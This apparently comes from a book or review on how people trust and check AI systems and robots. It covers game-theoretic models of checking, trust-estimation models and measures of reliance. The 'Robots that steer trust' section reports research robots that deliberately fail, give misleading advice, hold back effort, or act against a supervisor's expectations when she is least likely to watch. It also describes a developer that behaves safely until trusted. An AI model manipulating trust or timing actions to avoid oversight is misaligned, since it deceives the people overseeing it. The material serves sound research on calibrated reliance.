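The prisoner's dilemma is a harsh test because betrayal is always the better choice in a single round. Perret and colleagues run the same five strategies through two milder games. In the stag hunt, a player does best to cooperate if the other does, so the only risk in cooperating is that the other might not. In the snowdrift game, a player would rather leave the work to the other but does better to do it alone than to leave it undone, like a driver stuck behind a snowdrift with someone who won't dig.

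The trust-based strategy is common in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it clearly increases cooperation. In the stag hunt, it makes almost no difference as long as nobody makes mistakes. Players need conditional strategies only to get cooperation started. After that, those who always cooperate do well without ever checking, since their partners have nothing to gain by defecting. The stag hunt fits the case of a maker that earns more when its product works properly. A customer may need to check such a product at first, but has little reason to keep checking for betrayal.

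Perret and colleagues then add mistakes, giving each player a small chance of doing the opposite of what she intended. Under tit-for-tat, an accidental defection leads the other player to retaliate, and cooperation breaks down. A player who trusts her partner doesn't notice mistakes in rounds she doesn't check, so she keeps cooperating. If a well-meaning partner makes a mistake in 2% of rounds, a player who checks every round will catch at least one mistake in 64% of 50-round games, compared with about 26% for a player using the trust-based strategy.

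As mistakes become more common, constant defection partly replaces the trust-based strategy, which is still fairly common when players err in 5% of rounds. The strategy still increases cooperation at error rates up to 10%, and in the prisoner's dilemma the increase is greatest at 2% to 3%. Once players make mistakes, it increases cooperation in the stag hunt too. How much players should trust depends on the game. Lowering *q* from 25% to 4% increases cooperation in the two milder games but reduces it in the prisoner's dilemma.

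Overlooking mistakes may be less valuable with machines. It helps mainly by avoiding a feud, and a delivery robot doesn't retaliate when the supervisor carries a tray herself. She still gains something by overlooking an error, because if she caught it she would return to checking every trip. But in the game, she loses 2 points when she overlooks a mistake, as much as she gains in two good rounds. In the phone-call example, the wrong tray took up 100 minutes of staff time, over 30 times as long as the call that might have caught it.

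### Many users and many developers

In these games both sides choose from the same strategies. Users and developers of AI are in different positions, because users decide whether to adopt a product and developers decide how safe to make it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, give each side its own strategies. A developer is either always safe or always unsafe. A user has five options:

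- **Always use:** she uses the product and never checks.
- **Never use:** she does without it.
- **Tit-for-tat:** she tries it, checks every round, and uses it only if it was safe the last time.
- **Trust after a good run:** she plays tit-for-tat until she has seen three safe rounds in a row, then uses the product and checks 25% of the time.
- **Distrust after a bad run:** she plays tit-for-tat until she has seen three unsafe rounds in a row, then avoids the product and checks 25% of the time in case it has improved.

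A game lasts ten rounds. Using a safe product is worth 4 points a round to the user, and using an unsafe one costs her 0.8. If a check costs 0.5, her average payoffs per round are:

| The user's strategy | With a safe developer | With an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always use | 4 | −0.80 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| Trust after a good run | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| Distrust after a bad run | 3.50 | −0.32 |

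The developer earns 4 points in each round that somebody uses its product. Making the product safe costs 0.5 points a round, and a regulator fines the developer if it sells an unsafe one. With a fine of 0.1, a safe developer makes 3.5 points a round from each user. An unsafe developer makes 3.9 a round from users who never check, but averages only 0.39 a round from those who do, because they leave after the first round.

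Users who check can therefore keep developers making safe products even when the fine is far below the cost of safety. If everybody uses the product at least once, making it safe is more profitable as long as about 11% of users check. The other 89% then get a safe product without checking.

The same payoffs show why this may not last. Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can persist in a very large population:

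- Nobody uses AI and developers make it unsafe. This can persist if unsafe AI is worse for users than no AI.
- Everybody uses unsafe AI. This can persist if unsafe AI is still better than none, and the fine is lower than the cost of safety.
- Everybody uses safe AI. This can persist only if the fine is higher than the cost of safety.

Users don't check in any of these outcomes. If all developers behave the same way, a check finds nothing new, and a user who skips it saves money. Users who check can influence which outcome the population reaches, but they can't keep the population there. The supervisor had the same problem in the inspection game, where a well-behaved robot gave her no reason to keep watching it.

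### When checking becomes too expensive

The cost of a check determines how mixed the market must be before checking is worthwhile. Using the same payoffs, one can work out what a user should do for any given share of safe developers:

| Cost of a check | Never use if fewer are safe than | Use and check if the share is | Always use if more are safe than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 3% to 93% | 93% |
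| 0.5 | 8% | 8% to 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% to 20% | 20% |

If a check lowers the user's payoff by 0.1, checking is the best strategy in almost any market with both safe and unsafe developers. If it lowers the payoff by 1, the user should use the product without checking even when nearly four in five developers are unsafe, but avoid it if that share is slightly higher.

The simulations by Bashir and colleagues fit this pattern. With a fine of 0.1 and a low cost of checking, the strategy of distrusting after a bad run becomes the most common, and developers become safe. When checking costs 0.5, the population cycles. Users stop checking when developers are safe, developers then cut corners, and more watchful users return. When checking costs 1, most users at first adopt the product without checking, developers take advantage of them, and adoption collapses.

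In a version with 100 users and 100 developers, chance affects the results more. Tit-for-tat and the two strategies that reduce checking coexist at a cost of 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or 1, most users either always use the product or never use it, depending on the fine.

When checks cost little, the safe outcome is probably long-lasting but not permanent. The fine in those simulations is only a fifth of the cost of safety, so by the paper's analysis universal use of safe AI can't persist. As long as a check costs anything, users should gradually stop checking until fewer than 11% still do.

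Bashir and colleagues also let players learn from their own experience instead of copying others. Each player keeps a running estimate of what every strategy earns and usually picks the one with the highest estimate, but chooses at random 1% of the time. Developers then mostly stay safe at a cost of 1 and become fully unsafe only at about 2. If players experiment 10% of the time, 56% of developers are still safe at a cost of 2. Random experiments ensure that somebody is always checking. When players copy each other, checking can die out, which makes the population more fragile.

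Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments need both meaningful penalties and measures that make checking cheaper, such as accessible audits and standard documentation. The payoffs support this, but several of the conditions printed in the paper don't follow from them. For example, a user facing an unsafe developer loses less with tit-for-tat than with unchecked use only if a check costs less than 0.72, but the paper reverses the inequality. The paper also suggests that longer relationships favour unsafe developers, but in its payoff table they favour safe ones. A safe developer earns money in every round, while an unsafe developer loses any user who checks after the first round.

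A more serious limitation is that the model has no developer that behaves safely until users trust it and then becomes unsafe. An unsafe developer is exposed in the first round, so the model never tests the strategy of trusting after a good run. Suppose a developer made a safe product for three rounds and an unsafe one from then on. Over ten rounds, it would earn about 24 points from a user who trusts after a good run, compared with 3.9 for a developer that was unsafe from the start and 35 for one that stayed safe. From a user who never checks, it would earn 37.8. For safety to remain more profitable, about 20% of users would then have to keep checking instead of 11%, so users who rely on others to check are less protected than the published model implies.

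### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) replaced the formulas with language models. In each game, three copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played a user, a developer and a regulator. The user chose whether to trust the product, the developer whether to comply with the rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. The researchers described the payoffs in the prompt, and the players couldn't communicate.

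The two models often behaved in opposite ways. In single-round games, users played by GPT-4o usually didn't trust the product, but they became more trusting when they could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. Users played by Mistral Large mostly trusted the product, but became distrustful when they had that option. In ten-round games, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o cooperated at first but less over time, while its users trusted little throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation fell at first and then recovered.

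Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' answers reflected both the payoffs and attitudes to regulation from their training data. The user in their game has no option to check, so trust means adoption, as it does for most economists. The experiment therefore can't show whether language models check less as a good record grows. Because the answers depended so much on which model played, the experiment is also poor evidence about how human users would behave.

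### When unchecked use spreads

In the models so far, users stop checking because a product has a good record or because checking takes a lot of effort. They may also stop because their colleagues have. The simulation in which Biswas varied task difficulty also models this, with 400 users making choices over 100 rounds. The AI's quality is fixed, so checking can't improve it.

Each user learns about the AI from her own results. She finds out how good an answer was only if she verifies it. Otherwise she gets a weaker signal, which tends to make the answer look better than it was. A user who has stopped checking therefore sees a better-looking record than one who still checks, which gives her less reason to start again.

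With a poor AI and hard tasks, users verified 29% of the time. Letting them learn from one another's experience brought their opinions closer together but hardly affected average over-reliance. Biswas then made accepting an answer unchecked more attractive to users when more of their neighbours did so. As this social pull increased, verification fell from 29% to 0.2%, although neither the AI nor the users' skill at checking got worse. Over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52 on a measure that counts a half-wrong answer as half an error.

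The simulation also compares remedies for a case in which users verify 4% of the time. Making checks much easier raised that rate to 12%, weakening the social pull raised it to 17%, and showing users how often their neighbours verified raised it to 100%.

The remedies weren't equally strong, which makes that last result less impressive. Having all her neighbours accept answers unchecked adds 0.3 to the value a user puts on doing the same, while the remedy adds 1.0 to the value of verifying if all of them verify, as much as a correct answer is worth. Weaker versions of the remedy achieved only a partial recovery.

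The collapse also follows closely from the assumptions. Under the simulation's choice rule, an extra 0.3 multiplies the odds of accepting an answer rather than verifying it by about 20. The simulation shows that social pressure this strong would be enough to stop people checking a poor AI, but whether colleagues have anything like that much influence would have to be observed.

### Comparing the models with people

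Nobody has fitted any of these models to data on how people use machines. The figures of 2%, 11% and 20% depend on payoffs that researchers chose for convenience, and would change if the payoffs did. The reasons behind the figures are more general and remain useful as predictions: a partner needs less checking when it has more to lose from ending a long relationship, careful users protect careless ones, and a good record weakens the case for checking even though checks may have produced that record.

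One of the few relevant experiments that Perret and colleagues cite is a repeated trust game by Goeschl and Jarke (2017). Investors checked the trustee's actions less often when checking cost money, and less often in later rounds. Investors using the trust-based strategy would be expected to do both. But people might also check less in later rounds because they are bored, or because they have learned all they need to know about a partner whose behaviour never changes.

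A betrayal would help separate these explanations. A person who follows the trust-based strategy should, once she discovers one, go back to checking every round until the game ends. Someone who is merely bored should check more for a few rounds and then lose interest again. Perret and colleagues propose experiments in which people can pay to verify an AI's advice while the researchers vary how often the advice is right. If the researchers also had the AI start giving bad advice after a long run of good advice, they could measure how many bad answers each person accepted before noticing.

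## Estimating a person's trust from what they do

A supervisor who has stopped watching her robot may trust it, or she may just be bored. Researchers could ask her to rate her trust after every delivery, but answering takes time, and a busy person may answer carelessly. So they have tried to infer trust from what they can record, such as the machine's performance and how often the person has checked it or stepped in. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) gives some support for this, reporting that operators of a simulated industrial process monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

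### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. In their model, an operator's current trust depends on her trust a moment earlier, how well the plant is performing and whether a fault has occurred. A fault lowers trust immediately, and it still affects trust after it ends because current trust depends partly on earlier trust.

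Whether operators used the automation depended on more than their trust in it. Lee and Moray proposed that operators also consider their self-confidence, or how well they think they can control the plant by hand. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, examined this idea in four experiments with a plant of this kind. In a 1994 article, Lee and Moray concluded that people generally use the automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and take over when it doesn't.

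Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 7 out of 10. One rates her own skill at 5 and leaves the controller on, while the other rates hers at 9 and runs the plant by hand. An observer who saw only their actions would wrongly conclude that the second operator trusts the controller less. If an operator switched to automatic control after a bad morning at the manual controls, the observer would also wrongly conclude that she trusts the controller more than before, when she has only lost confidence in her own skill.

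### A model that counts successes and failures

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes a person's trust with a beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Good experiences increase α and bad ones increase β. The person's predicted trust is the average of the distribution, α/(α + β).

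She starts with values α<sub>0</sub> and β<sub>0</sub>, which represent her attitude before she has seen the machine work. Each success adds a weight w<sub>s</sub> to α, and each failure adds a weight w<sub>f</sub> to β. After n<sub>s</sub> successes and n<sub>f</sub> failures, the model therefore predicts

trust = (α<sub>0</sub> + n<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s</sub>) / (α<sub>0</sub> + n<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s</sub> + β<sub>0</sub> + n<sub>f</sub>w<sub>f</sub>)

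For most people in their data, w<sub>f</sub> was larger than w<sub>s</sub>. Suppose the hospital supervisor starts with α at 8 and β at 2, a success counts 1 and a failure counts 3:

| What she has seen | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Five successes | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Then one failure | 13 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Then seven more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Then another 13 successes | 33 | 5 | 0.87 |

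The failure lowers her trust by more than the five successes had raised it. She needs seven good deliveries to return to her starting level of trust, and 20 to return to the level she had just before the failure.

Each outcome also changes trust less as experience accumulates. Her trust falls from 0.80 to 0.62 if the robot's first delivery fails, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 if a failure follows 100 successes. If the robot's reliability *a* is constant, trust eventually approaches aw<sub>s</sub>/[aw<sub>s</sub> + (1 − a)w<sub>f</sub>]. For a robot that is right 90% of the time, this limit is 0.75 with these weights and would be 0.90 with equal weights.

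Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. The drones flagged possible threats in camera images with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and each person rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers started with typical values of the four parameters from the other 38 people, then adjusted them to fit the person's first 10 ratings and one more rating every 10 trials. The typical prediction error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.059 with a rating every two trials and rose to 0.085 with one every 25.

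The model did not fit everyone. Four people reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did, and some others' ratings rose and fell in a way the model could not track. Guo and Yang also acknowledge assuming that the machine's ability is constant, that its every result is a clear success or failure, and that the person learns of each result immediately.

The assumption of constant ability matters most when a partner behaves well until people check it less. After 100 successes, the supervisor in the example could watch the robot fail 35 times in a row before her predicted trust fell below 0.5. A real supervisor would surely lose trust sooner, as she would under the two-part belief, because a run of failures suggests that the robot has changed.

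The model also doesn't use what the person does. It predicts her ratings from the machine's record and her earlier ratings, so it would give the same estimate for a supervisor who watches every delivery as for one who watches none. The second supervisor may not even know about the failures that the model counts.

### Reading trust from interventions

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's OPTIMo model, published in 2015, estimates a person's trust partly from their actions. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, applies it to a supervisor who occasionally takes over from a robot. The model is a Bayesian network, a set of quantities linked by probabilities. The supervisor's trust at each moment depends on her trust a moment earlier and on the robot's recent performance. Her trust in turn affects how likely she is to take over and how she answers when asked about it. The software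 observes her takeovers and answers, and uses Bayes' rule to infer her probable level of trust. Xu then made robots adjust their behaviour when they lost trust, and tried this on drones, wheeled robots and autonomous cars.

Guo and Yang report an error of 0.139 for OPTIMo on their drone data, compared with 0.072 for their own model. But they removed the person's interventions from OPTIMo so that all the models used the same information, so the comparison doesn't show how well OPTIMo works with all the evidence it was built to use.

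Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, went a step further and had a robot plan its actions around its estimate of trust. A robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, the person can leave it alone or step in and move the object herself, which earns the team no points. The last column below follows from the points:

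| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Leaving it alone pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 75% |

Differences in stakes make some of a person's choices more informative than others. Suppose the robot's software assigns equal probability to two opinions the person might hold, that the robot has a 90% chance of managing any object or that it has a 60% chance. Chen and colleagues assume that she leaves the robot alone with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), where x is the number of points she expects to gain by doing so. If she stops the robot at the wine glass, the probability that she holds the more favourable opinion falls from 50% to 14%. If she stops it at a bottle, that probability falls only to 45%, because she had little to lose either way and her choice is therefore weak evidence of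 her opinion.

The model was fitted to choices and trust ratings from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures. When a person intervened, it stayed about the same or fell slightly, since someone who moves the glass herself never finds out whether the robot would have dropped it. The model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored trust (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), and it had at least three more parameters. If these are best-fit values, a standard test that allows for the extra parameters gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the fit alone is weak evidence that trust drove the choices.

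The experiments that followed give stronger evidence that the plan is useful. A robot that ignored trust reached for the wine glass first, because it was worth the most points. The robot that planned around trust started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In the online experiment, with 201 people, planning around trust reduced interventions by 31% for the glass and 54% for the can. In the experiment with a real robot arm and 20 people, it reduced interventions by 71% for the glass, and nobody stopped the robot from taking the can. The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention was unnecessary.

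Average trust ratings, however, did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes with the riskier objects raised trust more, which made up for the extra interventions. They didn't compare their robot with one that always takes the bottles first, which might have done as well without estimating trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar model for a robot that meets incidents along its route, and estimates the person's trust partly from her decisions to take over.

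### When checking depends on trust

Before a supervisor can intervene, she must decide whether to watch. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) includes this decision in its model. The robot can follow the plan its supervisor expects or a more efficient one that would surprise her, perhaps because she doesn't know that a corridor is open. Her trust has four levels, and the more she trusts the robot, the less often she watches and the later she steps in. In one version, she watches 100% of tasks at the lowest level, and 74%, 49% and 24% at the next three.

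If the robot follows the expected plan, her trust rises by one level. If it follows the more efficient plan while she is watching, her trust falls by one level. If she isn't watching, she learns only that it reached its goal, and her trust rises. In most of the calculations, the robot's best policy was to follow the expected plan at the two lower levels of trust and the more efficient plan at the two higher ones.

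They tried this policy in a ten-round game with 79 participants, nearly all of them students. In the last round, average trust was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose between the plans at random and 0.39 for one that always used the cheaper plan. A robot that always did what people expected gained trust faster, but its plans cost more.

The robot in this game got its estimate of trust from a questionnaire after every round, so the experiment didn't test whether a person's checks reveal their trust. The researchers also excluded anyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of the robot's behaviour. Some of the people excluded may have been the ones who trusted the robot most.

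### What a skipped check leaves open

Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that trust completely determines how often a person checks. This can't be true in general, because the decision to check also depends on the payoffs, as their own game shows. Participants earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal. They could earn another 100 by labelling images instead of watching, but they lost 200 if the robot then failed. If they watched and stopped a failing robot, they got 50.

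If a participant expects the robot to fail with probability *p*, and always spots a failure when she watches, then labelling images is worth 200 − 300*p* points on average and watching is worth 100 − 50*p*. She should watch only if she expects the robot to fail more than 40% of the time. If labelling earned 20 points instead of 100, that threshold would drop to 8%. Someone who expects a 20% failure rate would therefore label images in the first version of the game and watch the robot in the second, even though her trust in it is the same.

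Anyone watching the hospital supervisor faces the same problem. If she doesn't phone the ward, it may be because she thinks the robot rarely fails, but she may also be tired, dislike dealing with the nurses, or think a wrong tray does little harm. Economists call this an identification problem, because several explanations fit the same behaviour and more observations of the same kind won't tell them apart.

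An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time. In the earlier example, a call saved the supervisor 72 minutes on average whenever the delivery was wrong. Suppose researchers vary the length of the call and find that she phones only if it takes 5 minutes or less. By the cost threshold, she is acting as if the robot's error rate were 5/72, or about 7%. If her limit drops to 2 minutes after a month of good deliveries, the implied error rate has dropped to about 3%.

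This method has two weaknesses. It measures only the product of the error rate she expects and the loss she attaches to an error. If she privately thinks that a wrong tray matters half as much as the hospital says, her 5-minute limit implies an error rate of 14%. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying people according to the outcome, so that they know what an error costs. The limit would also drop if she were merely tired and every minute on the phone felt longer. The following changes help to tell these explanations apart:

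| What researchers change | What they learn |
|---|---|
| The time a check takes, or the pay for other work | How much effort affects her checking |
| The loss from an undetected error | How much the stakes affect it |
| The robot's record, as she sees it | How much her expectations affect it |
| Her practice at doing the job herself | How much her self-confidence affects whether she takes over |
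| When she gets a break | Whether she was skipping checks because she was tired |

Adding a second robot would help distinguish growing trust from tiredness. If she can see one robot's good record but learns nothing about the other's, growing trust should mainly reduce her checks on the first, while tiredness should reduce her checks on both. Researchers can also hold expectations steady while they vary effort and pay, as Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to do in their maze experiments.

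Outside the laboratory, an analyst may be unable to vary any of these. A company that has only a log of accepted answers can still look for natural changes, such as a software update that makes checking faster. Without such a change, the company can measure from the log how much people rely on the product, but any estimate of their trust depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about the other factors that affect reliance.

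### Robots that steer trust

A robot that can estimate trust can also act to change it. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass 90% of the time, and allowed it to fail on purpose with other objects. The robot reached for the can first. If the person did not step in, the software inferred that her trust was high, and the robot then deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. This policy scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximize trust.

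The deliberate failures protect the glass and bring her trust closer to what is warranted on the task that matters most. They also give her a false belief about how well the robot can carry bottles. Chen and colleagues chose this method because their robot arm couldn't speak, but an on-screen warning that it often drops glasses would have been more honest and wasted less effort.

Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot uses its estimate of its supervisor's trust to decide when to do something she would object to, and it does so when she is least likely to be watching. The betrayer in the repeated game timed its betrayal the same way. Here the purpose is benign, because Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot understands the task correctly and that the more efficient plan works. They suggest that if the robot might be wrong, designers could add a large penalty for failures nobody sees, so that it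 doesn't build up more trust than it deserves. A manufacturer with less benign aims could leave out the penalty and use the same estimate to identify customers who had stopped checking.

A robot's use of a trust estimate also depends on how its designers expect distrustful people to behave. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The researchers compared two models of a person who doesn't trust the advice. She ignores it and relies on her own information in the disuse model, and does the opposite of what it recommends in the reverse psychology model.

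Suppose her trust is 0.2. Under the reverse psychology model, she then follows the robot's advice 20% of the time and does the opposite 80% of the time. If the scan shows a threat, the robot can get her to wear the gear 80% of the time by telling her not to. Its advice then turns out to be wrong, which lowers her trust and makes her more likely to do the opposite next time. A robot that aims only to complete the mission will therefore drive her trust down once it is already low. Under the disuse model, the robot doesn't give bad advice because it gains nothing by doing so.

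Their remedy is to reward the robot for gaining trust, with a bonus each time its advice proves right. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last, while the team loses 110 points if it meets a threat without the gear. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, even when trust was slightly below the halfway point. But at the last site, it would still mislead a person who distrusted it.

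When trust started at 0.67, the remedy barely increased the team's loss. When trust started at 0.33 and the person actually did the opposite, the remedy raised the average loss over the mission from 768 to 833 points for a robot with an accurate scanner, but her trust ended at 0.35 instead of 0.22. If the robot expected reverse psychology but the person used her own judgement, the bonus reduced the loss from 809 to 763. The loss would have been 711 if the robot had assumed from the start that she would use her own judgement. These results all come from simulations, and the evidence Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from dealings between people. Until someone shows that users treat robots this way, it seems safer not to build in the assumption.

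*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) uses "trust" in a narrower sense. In its model, a trusting person assumes that a robot acts on its own goals and never chooses an action to influence her. In one example, a person and a robot have two turns to set a table. Only one of them can carry plates on a given turn, and can carry at most two. Each plate is worth 1 point to each of them. Carrying *n* plates at once subtracts 0.2*n*² points from the robot's score or 0.25*n*² from the person's, depending on who carries them.

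If the person knows that carrying is easy for the robot, the robot carries two plates on each turn, and it scores 2.4 while she scores 4. But if she doesn't know, the robot can bring only one plate on the first turn. A trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates herself on the second turn. The robot then scores 2.8 and she scores 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

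A more suspicious person might realise that the robot could be holding back. If she already has good reason to think that carrying is easy for it, her suspicion protects her, and the robot does best to carry all four plates. If she starts with no idea, the robot can still get her to carry two. Misleading a person can sometimes benefit her. When Losey and Sadigh simulated a person and a robot pushing a table together, the robot at first pulled it the wrong way to get her to take over, and both scored better than under the two alternatives tested.

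They also asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. In some trials, the robot began by unbalancing the pendulum to get people more involved. The volunteers put in more effort, but the pendulum spent less time upright. This shows little about trust, since anyone would have to work harder when the robot unbalances the pendulum. The volunteers' answers to a questionnaire are more informative. They felt they understood both robots about equally well, but mostly disagreed that the disruptive one was trying to keep the pendulum upright, which was in fact part of its goal.

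## Telling whether reliance is well calibrated

To tell whether a person trusts a machine too much or too little, we need a record of when the machine was right and what she did each time. Her level of trust isn't enough, because a supervisor who hardly ever checks may be right to trust a very good robot, and one who checks constantly may be wasting her time.

Suppose the hospital installs a program that reads the label on each tray and says whether it belongs on the east ward or the west ward. The supervisor sees its answer and makes the final decision. An audit of 200 trays later establishes which answers were right:

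| | She accepts the answer | She rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is right | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| The program is wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

Her over-reliance is the share of wrong answers she accepts, 24 of 40, or 60%. Her under-reliance is the share of right answers she rejects, 10 of 160, or about 6%. She accepts 174 of the 200 answers, a raw acceptance rate of 87%.

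The raw acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of calibration because people can have the same rate while accepting very different answers. Someone who accepted all 160 right answers and 14 wrong ones would also accept 87%, and would send 186 trays to the right ward. Someone who accepted all 40 wrong answers and 134 right ones would have the same rate but send only 134 trays to the right ward. The supervisor sends 166 to the right ward.

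Some researchers measure appropriate reliance as the share of a machine's answers that a person correctly accepts or correctly rejects. Suppose a person scores 83% with a machine that is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted 87% of its answers at random would score 72%, and someone who accepted them all would score 80%. If a machine is usually right, the score can therefore rise because people have become less critical. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explaining an AI's advice in words raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could explain. There was no sign that explanations had helped them tell right advice from wrong.

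### What the person would have done alone

The supervisor might have sent some of the 24 trays to the wrong ward even without the program, so an over-reliance of 60% may overstate how often it misled her. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer once before they see the machine's advice and again afterwards. They point out that it matters ethically whether a machine's advice led someone to abandon a right answer or only failed to correct a wrong one.

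Suppose the supervisor had written down her own answer for each tray first:

| Her first answer | The program's answer | Trays | Trays on which she ends up with the program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the cases where her own answer differs from the program's. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which she switches to the program's answer when it is right and hers was wrong, here 30/40 or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her own answer when it is right and the program's is wrong, here 16/20 or 80%. She accepted 24 wrong answers in all, but the program misled her on only four of those trays. On the other 20, she had made the same mistake herself.

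If she had followed the program every time, she would have got 160 trays right. By sometimes keeping her own answer instead, she gets 16 right that the program got wrong and 10 wrong that the program got right. Her total is therefore 166, six more than the program's and 26 more than the 140 she would have got right alone.

Neither measure means much without the other. A person who never changed her mind would have a relative self-reliance of 100%. If she switched at random in 30% of all disagreements, she would score 30% on AI reliance and 70% on self-reliance without distinguishing good advice from bad.

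The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues produced almost exactly that result. In it, 199 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance averaged 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%, so people switched about 30% of the time when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but these figures suggest that people mostly just stuck to their first answers.

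For a second group, the display highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% in this group, and the difference from the first group was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Self-reliance was about the same as in the first group, at 69.5%. The second group switched 39% of the time when the advice was right and 31% when it was wrong, so they may have been slightly able to tell good advice from bad. This ability was hard to show on this task, because people working alone were right only about 55% of the time and many of their correct first answers must have been lucky guesses.

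Explanations can also move the two measures in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The same pattern would appear if people followed advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

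The method requires the user's first answer, which people rarely write down outside a laboratory. Asking for it also changes the task. People who have committed to an answer may give the machine less weight. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this is partly why their participants seldom switched. They suggest instead predicting the first answer from data on how people handle similar cases alone, but errors in that prediction would carry over into the measures.

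They also call reliance appropriate only if the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. If a machine is right 99% of the time and its errors follow no pattern, a person does best to accept every answer, but she fails that standard because she only matches the machine. Other researchers use the terms differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, shows that switching from a wrong answer to the machine's right one counts as "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Two studies that report opposite changes in over-reliance may therefore have observed the same behaviour.

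### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

Counting errors after the event can also be unfair. If a program is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of tray, accepting its answer there is a good decision even on the tenth occasion. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people instead with someone who makes the best possible use of the information available at the time. (The lead author, Ziyang Guo, is not the Guo who modelled trust with a beta distribution.)

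A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she follows the machine. The supervisor and the program disagreed about 60 trays, and she followed the program on 34 of them, so her reliance level is about 57%.

The best level depends on what she could have told by looking at the trays. Suppose 40 of the 60 disagreements involved printed labels, and the program was right on 36 of those. The other 20 involved handwritten labels, and the program was right on only 4. Someone who knew this would follow the program on printed labels and her own judgment on handwritten ones. She would get 36 + 16 = 52 of the disagreements right, along with the 120 trays on which both answers were right.

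| Who decides | Trays right |
|---|---|
| The supervisor, always using her first answer | 140 |
| The program alone | 160 |
| The supervisor, as she actually decided | 166 |
| An ideal decision-maker who may follow the program on only 34 disagreements | 167.2 |
| An ideal decision-maker with no such limit | 172 |

The baseline is 160, from the better of the two fixed policies, and the benchmark is 172. Combining the two sources can therefore gain at most 12 trays, and the supervisor gains 6. The row with 34 disagreements shows why she misses the other 6. She loses 4.8 trays, or 40% of the possible gain, because she follows the program too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses the other 1.2, or 10%, because she doesn't always pick the right cases to follow it on, which they call discrimination loss.

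By this standard, she under-relies on the program, because she follows it in 57% of disagreements and the ideal decision-maker follows it in 67%. Yet her over-reliance in the first table was 60%. She would have made most of the errors counted in that figure anyway, and no rule for settling disagreements could have prevented them. A manager who saw only the 60% might tell her to be more sceptical, and she would then get fewer trays right.

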